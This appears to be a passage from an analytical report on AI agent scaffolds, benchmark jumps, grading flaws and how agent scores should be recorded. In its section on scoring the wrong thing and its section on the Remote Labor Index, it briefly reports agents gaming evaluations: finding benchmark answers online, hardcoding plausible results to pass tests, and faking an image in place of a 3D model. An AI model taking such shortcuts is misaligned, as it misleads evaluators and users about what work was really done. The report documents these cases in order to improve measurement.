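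The choice of scale also affects the size of a real jump. Suppose the error rate per step was 20% a year ago and is 10% today, and an engineer then adds the checker that reduces it to 1%. Here is the size of the jump under four reasonable ways of extending the past year's trend:

| Metric and assumed trend | A year ago | Before the checker | With the checker | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
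| Accuracy per step, linear | 80% | 90% | 99% | 0.9 |
| Error rate per step, exponential | 20% | 10% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Success on 20-step task, linear | 1.2% | 12% | 82% | 6.3 |
| Success on 20-step task, exponential | 1.2% | 12% | 82% | 0.8 |

AI Impacts would count none of these as a discontinuity, since each represents less than ten years of progress. That cutoff makes sense for ships and bridges, but in AI a jump of three years' progress would be a major event. Computer chess improved so steadily that Grace found a result four years ahead of the trend eye-catching. For AI agents, reporting the size of a step, along with the metric and the assumed trend, is more useful than asking whether it passes a fixed cutoff.

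### Why broad measures look smoother

These jumps seem to conflict with the steady growth that Koh and Magee found in energy and information technology over more than a century. The Atlantic telegraph helps resolve the conflict, because AI Impacts measured progress in communication both ways.

For a message of 140 characters, the first cable was a jump of 2,085 years. But on a broader metric, the amount of information a technology can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, the group found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. A cable that reaches halfway across the ocean can't send a message to London, but on the broader metric it scores half as much as a complete cable of the same capacity. Shorter lines on land could therefore raise the record long before any cable crossed the Atlantic.

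Even among messages sent across the Atlantic, the jump depended on length. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

Koh and Magee's broad metrics cover many kinds of use, so a new device can enter the record through whichever use it suits first, when it is only slightly better than the old one. A narrow task with a minimum requirement excludes the device during that period. The individual steps in the broad metrics also tend to even out because many devices improve at different times.

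Broad measures don't always improve smoothly, however. Grace gives a counterexample, despite finding it intuitive that narrow trends would average out. If rockets start below other flying objects but gain altitude faster, the overall altitude record will bend sharply when rockets overtake them. The record doesn't jump, because both are at the same altitude at that point.

AI Impacts sought out likely jumps and measured their size in years of progress, while Koh and Magee judged central functions by eye on logarithmic graphs. A jump in a slow-moving trend can be hard to see on such a graph. For example, a sudden improvement of only 32% in the energy stored per kilogram of battery would be a ten-year discontinuity.

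### Which jumps matter?

One objection to this line of research is that it counts jumps in things nobody was trying to improve. Petroleum use may jump when oil replaces another fuel, but people want warm homes, and the cost of heating one may hardly change. A sudden jump is less likely in an outcome that many people are already working hard to improve, because they have probably found most of the easy gains.

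The historical record gives this objection some support. AI Impacts separated product features from measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The six trends closer to purpose averaged only 0.3 discontinuities each, none of them large. The three trends that tried to capture overall value, including cost, had none. Grace warns that value was especially hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed some discontinuities.

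Several of the biggest jumps did little for the people who paid for them. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In Atlantic travel, progress was much steadier when shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest liner. In its case study, AI Impacts treats this steadier progress as weak evidence that jumps are more common in metrics that get less attention.

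Nuclear weapons show why the objection shouldn't be taken too far. The United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars, and the jump in explosive energy per unit of weight was one of the largest of the ten. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper. But because aircraft can carry only limited weight, the jump meant that a single one could now destroy a city. Cost per explosion, the broader economic measure, would not have shown this change, which mattered most.

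## Have new scaffolds produced jumps in what AI can do?

AI Impacts had decades of records for ships, aircraft and explosives, but most benchmarks for AI agents are only a few years old, and researchers tend to replace them once scores get high. Still, some new systems have far outscored their predecessors when released. For each one, we can ask how fast scores had been rising, how far it exceeded that trend, whether its model had changed, and what the run cost.

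### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published study by running the study's code. It uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a README. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run and find the requested results in the output. It passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

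In September 2024 the best agent passed 21% of these tasks. It used CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the researchers had adapted from a general-purpose one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard later tested newer models, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, raised the record to 51% with CORE-Agent. The newer Opus 4.5 scored only 42% with the same scaffold.

In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported much better results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The CORE-Bench leaderboard's team checked them and announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model had scored 78%. The gain of 36 points with the same model is 16 of the 45 tasks, too many to be luck. The run was also cheaper: the leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a total cost of $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, ignoring discounts for repeated text.

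Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of tiny numerical differences, and one task depended on a dataset that was no longer online. Fixing these problems raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. About two-thirds of the 53-point gain from 42% to 95% came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading fixes. This split is rough because the leaderboard still lists CORE-Agent's uncorrected score, which might also have risen with the fixes.

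Before Carlini's result, the record had been rising by about 33 percentage points a year. At that rate, the jump from 51% to 78% would have taken almost ten months. It came four months after the previous record, so the new system was about half a year ahead of the trend.

Even half a year may be too much, because Claude Code already existed when the earlier models came out. Carlini ran some of them in it too:

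| Model and release date | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

If someone had run each model in Claude Code when it was released, the record might have gone from 51% in August to 62% in September and 78% in November. The last step would have been less than three months ahead of the trend, assuming earlier versions of Claude Code worked as well. Part of the jump occurred because nobody had tried an available scaffold earlier, much as the US price index missed most of the fall in car prices because it didn't include cars until 1935.

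Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, so the scaffold wasn't better for every model. The leaderboard's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### What remained after the repairs

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later rebuilt the benchmark. They found errors in 15 of the hardest tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything, for instance by reading it from a file that was already in the folder. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Here are the scores on the new version:

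| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between the scaffolds shrank from 36 points to 8. The remaining gap amounts to three tasks and could easily be chance. It's unclear how much repairing the tasks narrowed the gap, because other settings differed too. CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task, compared with 45 minutes for the other scaffolds, and Opus 4.5 used its reasoning mode in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Either way, the original 36-point gap is a poor estimate of what Claude Code adds to the model's ability to reproduce research.

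GPT-5.4 still gained 44 points from switching to Codex. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of CORE-Agent's weakness to how agents read results. GPT-5.4 looked at an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex runs. Agents often turned to images after failing to run the code properly, and in those cases they were right only about half the time.

A scaffold update can also cause a sudden drop. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it stopped sooner and ran about two-thirds as many commands.

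### Checking and revising Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems a year and requires full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a scaffold in which one model both writes and examines the proofs:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigor over reaching an answer.
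2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. In a separate call, it goes through the solution step by step and lists errors and gaps.
4. It can review the list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution, and the scaffold returns to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks. It rejects one if serious problems keep coming back.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the scaffold solved five of the six problems from 2025. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, which would be 36 of the contest's 42 points. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests, had found that the best models scored below 40% on the same problems, even though each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

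The two tests used the same models but different amounts of computing. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so each later step gave it more room to reason. Huang and Yang also repeated the procedure as many times as they needed, and their first solutions to two problems used hints about the method. They later solved both without hints, using more computing. More computing alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because 32 attempts per problem also take a lot of computing. But the effect of the checking remains uncertain because the amounts of computing weren't matched.

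The best evidence comes from MathArena, which ran the published code with Gemini on a different contest, a 2025 university competition held after the code's release. Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the scaffold. Those scores would have ranked 92nd and third among the 434 human contestants.

Checking didn't help with the sixth Olympiad problem, which all three models failed. Gemini's attempt rested on a false assumption about where tiles could go. A model may well repeat such a mistake when it checks its own solution.

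The scaffold was a large improvement for these models but not for the best available systems. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level in 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance all announced strong results on the 2025 problems. Epoch AI argued that Google's result only brought out abilities that available models already had. Huang and Yang's experiment supports this view because their scaffold got a similar result from publicly available models.

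By 2026 models no longer needed the loop. The coding-tool company Cline gave several models that year's problems with a single instruction to submit their best solution. GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks, and the small DeepSeek V4 Flash reached gold-medal level for 12 cents. Other AI models graded the solutions, but different groups have reproduced Sol's perfect score.

### Purpose-built systems for ARC-AGI

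The nonprofit ARC Prize runs tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions.

For the first two tests, ARC Prize gives a model the puzzle and requires it to return a grid without tools or an agent scaffold. Purpose-built systems go on a separate community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported. ARC Prize occasionally verifies an exceptional score on hidden tasks if the system's full code is public and a run costs no more than $10,000.

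In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a model's answers. The system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The best model without such a scaffold, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq reported that Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold reached a score similar to Gemini 3 Pro's 54%, at about $60 per puzzle.

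Poetiq reached 54% about four months earlier than the previous rate of progress would suggest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the earlier record, a verified score of 29.4% from mid-September, for a scaffold by Jeremy Berman. The record rose by about 8 points over the next ten weeks, to the mark Opus 4.5 set in November. At that rate, it would have reached 54% around April 2026.

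Models soon caught up without the scaffold. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026, and The Decoder reports 90.4% for the later Claude Opus 5. The Decoder also mentions the objection that Poetiq's method may work only on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize agreed that such scaffolds had so far been specific to one domain, but expected developers to build more general versions into commercial products.

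### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's score can depend on what information the scaffold retains. ARC Prize tests models in two scaffolds and reports the results separately. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and to compress long conversations.

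Brian Buntz (2026) of *R&D World* reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the adapter. The standard run cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the adapter run cost $18,817, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter.

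Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which it scored using the adapter, with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard scaffold. The new model added 55 points in the standard scaffold, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its score.

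It's debatable whether the adapter gives the model extra help or removes a handicap. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move is working under a limit that its developer's customers can avoid. The standard scaffold is still useful for comparing companies, because it is the same for every model.

Independent developers got high scores even earlier. On the public games, the best self-reported score from an outside team rose from 50% in March 2026 to 63% in May, 78% on July 1 and 99% on July 15. The system that reached 99% cost only $400 to run. It writes a Python model of each game, checks the model and uses it to plan moves. The winner of the first milestone prize, announced by ARC Prize (2026), also has a small model write and run Python.

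Developers could study the public games, which may explain much of these results. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize used a scaffold containing as much human knowledge as possible, which scored 95% on those games. The Decoder describes a similar test in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, where the scaffold's strategy for the first game was useless.

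### Dozens of agents and a proof checker

Two mathematical results from the fall of 2026 look more like jumps than any of these scores. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished the work in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

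Earlier projects of this kind took years. In 2012 a team led by the mathematician Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one part of the classification, after six years of work. The theorem's original proof was 255 pages long.

The model, the number of agents, the proof checker and human direction could all have contributed to the new speed. No published single-agent run separates their effects, but there are reasons to think each one mattered.

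A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking helps most when many steps all have to be right, as in a long proof. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right and retries each failed step until it passes, a proof of 10,000 steps should take about 11,100 attempts (10,000 ÷ 0.9). Errors make the work take longer but no longer ruin the result. The checker also doesn't share the model's blind spots, unlike the examiner in Huang and Yang's scaffold.

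Using many agents mainly saves time. If 36 agents worked without a break for 11 days, they did 396 agent-days of work, which would take a single agent about 13 months. That assumes the work divides perfectly. Mathematicians break long proofs into lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), so much of the work probably divides well.

Other tasks may not benefit from more helper agents. Nadgir and colleagues let GPT-5.4 in Codex use up to one, three, six or nine helpers on the repaired CORE-Bench. The scores were 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%, with no sign that more helpers were better. But scores this high left little room for improvement, and reproducing one paper is harder to split among agents than a 15,000-page proof.

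The human contribution is the hardest to estimate. Someone has to choose the theorem, plan the work and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A proof checker can't catch a wrong statement, because a valid proof of it would still pass. The model must also be good enough to find a valid step in a reasonable number of attempts. If its chance of success per attempt were one in a million, even a perfect checker and dozens of agents would help little.

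### Smooth averages over 134 tasks

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) found much more regular progress. It gave agents 134 long tasks, including scientific problems, software projects, formal proofs and games, with feedback along the way. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models worked on each task three times for 12 hours, and some runs lasted up to 72 hours. The study covers about 38,000 hours of work in total.

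The researchers recorded each agent's best score so far and averaged it over all the tasks. For every model, the average closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling at t_mid, 75% at three times t_mid and 90% at nine times t_mid. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within about one point.

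The individual tasks were far less regular. Some scores rose gradually, while others stayed flat for hours and then jumped. The average hides these jumps because a sudden 40-point gain on one of 134 tasks moves it by only 0.3 points. The fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks. They take this as evidence of a law that emerges across many tasks, but averaging alone would produce much of the smoothness. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't strongly favor this formula.

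EdgeBench also differs from the cases above because its curves show an agent improving during a single run. The model and scaffold stay fixed, so the curves can't show whether a new scaffold produces a jump.

The study's comparison of successive models is more relevant. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of learning during a task roughly doubled every three months. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold in a year. The estimate covers less than a year of releases, so it's a weak basis for a long forecast. But if the trend held, a scaffold that doubled an agent's learning speed would put the agent only three months ahead.

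### How far ahead of the trend?

The three scaffold gains with enough data for an estimate were all months ahead, rather than years:

| System | Earlier record used | Step | Ahead of the trend by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, CORE-Bench | 11 months | 51% to 78% | 3 to 6 months |
| Poetiq's system, ARC-AGI-2 | 10 weeks | 37.6% to 54% | About 4 months |
| Astra in the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 | 5 months | 62.7% to 99.9% | About 3 months |

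The last estimate uses scores in the standard scaffold, which rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. All three estimates are rough because the earlier records are short.

None of these steps comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but none of them could have. On CORE-Bench, the record was 51% and rising by 33 points a year. The remaining 49 points equaled about a year and a half of progress, and four months had already passed, so even a perfect score would have been only about 14 months ahead of the trend. A percentage that rises this fast reaches 100 long before any system can get ten years ahead, so the test can't distinguish an important new scaffold from a minor one on such a benchmark.

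The Olympiad scaffold doesn't pass either, because it didn't clearly beat the best existing systems. There was also hardly a trend to compare it with, since the only data came from the 2024 and 2025 contests.

The formal proofs are the only real candidates for a ten-year discontinuity. The classification's human proof is about 59 times as long as that of the odd order theorem, and Axiom Math finished it 14 years later. If no much longer proof had been formalized in between, the size of the jump would depend on how fast the record had been growing before:

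size = ln(59) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth) − 14 years

The jump is more than ten years if earlier growth was below about 18% a year. It would be almost 29 years at 10% growth and about 1.5 years at 30%. Two proofs aren't enough to tell which rate is right, and pages are a crude measure of difficulty. The calculation leaves out the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which appeared a month earlier and also relies on a large body of other mathematics.

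Even if the classification counts as a discontinuity, it wouldn't be due to the scaffold alone, because the models, the proof-checking software and the libraries of formalized mathematics also changed between 2012 and 2026.

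## What must a task-level measure record to be useful for tracking progress?

The Olympiad results were hard to interpret because the computing budgets didn't match. Anyone who wants to use a score later needs to know how it was produced.

### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard works

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), whose data Gundlach and colleagues used to compare models with scaffolds, is the most thorough attempt to collect this information. It uses nine benchmarks that cover web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold on only two of these benchmarks.

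The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs nine benchmarks with common software. A scaffold needs only one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The software starts the virtual machines, runs hundreds of tasks at once, sends the answers to the benchmark's own grader, and logs every model call and its price. This cuts the time to run a benchmark from weeks to hours. The published study covers nine models and 21,730 runs, and cost about $40,000. It compared two scaffolds on three of the benchmarks, and the leaderboard has since added others.

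Shared software matters because a technical fault can be mistaken for a weakness in the model. On three of the benchmarks, agents hit obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The same model name can also refer to different versions. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that resellers may run a compressed version under the original name. A record must therefore include the provider and the date as well as the model.

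The team also inspected the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search thousands of transcripts for behavior that researchers describe. They then checked a sample of its findings by hand.

### What accuracy costs

A scaffold can raise its accuracy by calling the model more often, which costs more. On two of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialist scaffold with a general-purpose one in 24 pairs of runs, using the same model within each pair. The specialist scored higher in 20 pairs, and it also cost more in 20. From the accuracy figures alone, a reader couldn't tell whether a higher score came from better design or more spending.

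The leaderboard therefore plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that give the best accuracy for their price. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, was on the frontier in only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy. Raising a model's reasoning effort failed to do so in 21 of 36 comparisons.

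In the study's tests on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with one called Browser-Use cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the cost gap to the scaffold, but the models differ too, so this comparison can't show how much of the ninefold gap comes from each.

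Dollar costs go out of date when model prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, which makes any agent built on it look up to five times cheaper even if the agent hasn't changed. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one benchmark when usage was measured in dollars and in three when it was measured in tokens. A useful record gives both tokens and dollars, with the date of the prices.

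### One run is not enough

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on 15 of the shop tasks, and 0.867 when the researchers ran the same setup again, because two tasks changed from failure to success. This increase is half the largest gap between scaffolds in the same experiment.

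By the same calculation as for the Qwen Code releases, disagreement on two of 15 tasks gives a single run a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Averaging four runs of each task would halve it, and reducing it to one point would take about 44 runs. These figures are rough because they are based on only two disagreements. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't measure how the agent would do on others, which requires a larger set.

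An average over repeated runs still may not show how an agent fails. The same paper tested models on ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same average over 50 runs, 0.930 and 0.924. But GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's scored 0.787. Haiku may be the better choice for someone who can't check every result.

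### Scores for the wrong thing

ComtradeBench's original grader checked the format of a submission and the agent's own description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave 0.987 to both the correct records and an invented set, and 0.648 to an empty file. The original scaffold was just as much of a problem because it handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. On the published leaderboard, the two best agents scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

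The researchers then tested changes to the scaffold and the grader, separately and together, on seven models. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so a better grader couldn't tell them apart. The new scaffold made the models do the work themselves, but the old grader still gave 0.523 to a model whose records were all wrong. The scores ranged from 0 to 1 in line with data quality only when both the scaffold and the grader were changed.

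This is an extreme case, and the researchers chose a benchmark they already knew well. Of the nine benchmarks whose graders they examined, it was the only one that graded purely on form. Six mainly checked the outcome, as τ-bench does. But an agent that does nothing still passes 5 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, because the right response in those tasks is to leave the database alone. Running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score alongside the others takes almost no effort.

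A scaffold can also contain the answers. One of the scaffolds distributed with τ-bench shows the model worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some of the examples were tasks from the airline test. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

Agents find shortcuts on their own, too. On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require searching the web, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight logged cases. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. Any of these shortcuts can raise the scores in a best-system series without making the system more useful.

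Pass-or-fail grading also gives very different failures the same score. An agent that gives up on a booking gets zero, and so does one that pays with the wrong credit card. The leaderboard publishes its logs, so readers can look for such cases.

### When scaffolds disagree about models

Even with careful grading, a ranking of models may hold only for the scaffold that produced it. In October 2026 Hardy and colleagues measured how well two scaffolds agree when they run the same models on the same n tasks:

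agreement = (M + T/n) ÷ (M + T/n + S + R/n)

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and T is the variance due to models being good at different tasks. S is the variance due to models suiting different scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. If S is large, agreement stays low no matter how many tasks there are.

Agreement ran from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These numbers work like correlations, so if performance follows a bell curve, they imply a chance that any two models stay in the same order when the scaffold changes:

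chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(agreement) ÷ π

| Benchmark | Agreement (95% interval) | Chance that two models keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 0.15 (0.004 to 0.58) | 55% (50% to 70%) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) | 82% (72% to 90%) |

On Online Mind2Web, the ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another only slightly better than chance, though the interval on this estimate is wide because the benchmark has only two scaffolds and 13 models. A likely reason, based on Kapoor and colleagues' results, is that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Rankings are more stable on CORE-Bench Hard, but about one pair of models in six would still swap places in a different scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 did when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent.

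Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Using more scaffolds helps more, as does using more benchmarks if the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give 0.71 for around $8,100, compared with $47,000 for the full set of tasks.

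Testing on only 14 tasks would save effort but make progress on a single function hard to track. The score would have a standard error of up to 13 points, so most real improvements would be too small to distinguish from noise. Hardy and colleagues also find that absolute scores are less reliable than rankings, and a best-system series depends on absolute scores.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

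Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. The card would cover where the agent runs, its tools, how it manages the history, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks its work, and what it needs permission to do. For comparing models, they accept either a fixed scaffold or a crossed design with at least two models and two scaffolds.

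The proposal comes with a supporting experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models that were close together on a public ranking. Moving from a bare scaffold to one with retries, checks and error recovery raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds.

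The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is a single attempt out of 200. Because Zhang and colleagues picked similar models, the scaffold was also bound to look important by comparison. But buyers also tend to choose between similar models, and a gain of 8.5 points from an unnamed scaffold could easily determine which one they pick.

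*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* makes a similar proposal for claims that AI has solved open mathematical problems. It separates the model from the scaffold and from the outside information the agent could reach. Its audit found that public reports often lacked the details a reader would need to tell these three apart.

The main objection is that a user buys a whole agent and doesn't need to know which part is responsible for its performance. The reliability study gives this some support, because it found that rankings of complete systems were much more reliable than rankings of models.

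This is a good reason not to require one standard scaffold, but a poor reason to oppose disclosure. Users who care only about the whole system still need to know which system produced the score. A scaffold's name is of very little use to them without its version, as EPAM's widely varying SWE-bench results showed. Leaderboards could reasonably refuse entries that lack a version, a budget and a list of tools.

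Companies may not want to publish their prompts, and a leaderboard could let them keep the prompts private. Outsiders could then rerun the product but not explain why it works. Even with disclosure, a developer could try fifty scaffolds and report only the best one. Zhang and colleagues don't resolve that problem. Asking developers how many versions they tried would be a first step.

### Do the tasks stand for work people want?

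Even a perfectly documented score is of limited use if nobody wants the task done. Two benchmarks try to avoid this problem by using paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's output with a professional's. Gizmodo reports that GDPval's first version covered 44 jobs in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent passes if a "reasonable client" would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

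GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, according to Aigazine, but Scale Labs lists it at 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The settings may have differed, but probably not enough to explain that gap. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that took people a median of 11.5 hours and often require several kinds of files, including video and 3D models. "Paid work" is too broad to treat as a single function, so a forecast needs to name the kind of work.

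Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison table gives no scaffold or budget for these scores and refers readers to a separate document for the methods.

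Part of the rise to 15.8% may have come from changes in the agents' setup rather than from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July agents ran in Claude Code or Codex, with added software for operating a desktop. A second agent criticized each piece of work, and the first revised it. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. The paper reports no run of an older model under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new setup.

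The choice of judge matters as much. CAIS built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on four older systems. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the systems nearly correctly, but if CAIS had switched to it that month, the index would have shown a large improvement that hadn't happened. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file.

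Even an accurate 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, because the projects come from only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelancing site Upwork and exclude work that involves talking with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can take over a whole profession.

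Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round covered six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks come from one small organization, but they include gathering context that a client's brief would mostly provide.

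### A specimen record

Here is a possible record for Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index, with entries from CAIS and Scale Labs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task, defined by its output | Work that a reasonable client would accept as at least equal to the freelancer's, given the same brief and files |
| Result | 15.8% of projects, judged by people |
| Model | Claude Fable 5, high reasoning effort |
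| Scaffold and version | Claude Code with desktop control and a critic agent; version not stated |
| Tools | Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Budget | $150 and 24 hours per project, with a graphics processor if needed |
| Attempts | One final submission per project, after revisions; no repeat runs reported |
| Cost | Actual spending not stated; at most $150 per project |
| Date | July 2026 |
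| Human baseline | Median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project; mean of 28.9 hours and $633 |

The record should also include the number of projects attempted. The first published figure was 16.1%, and 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If the agent had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

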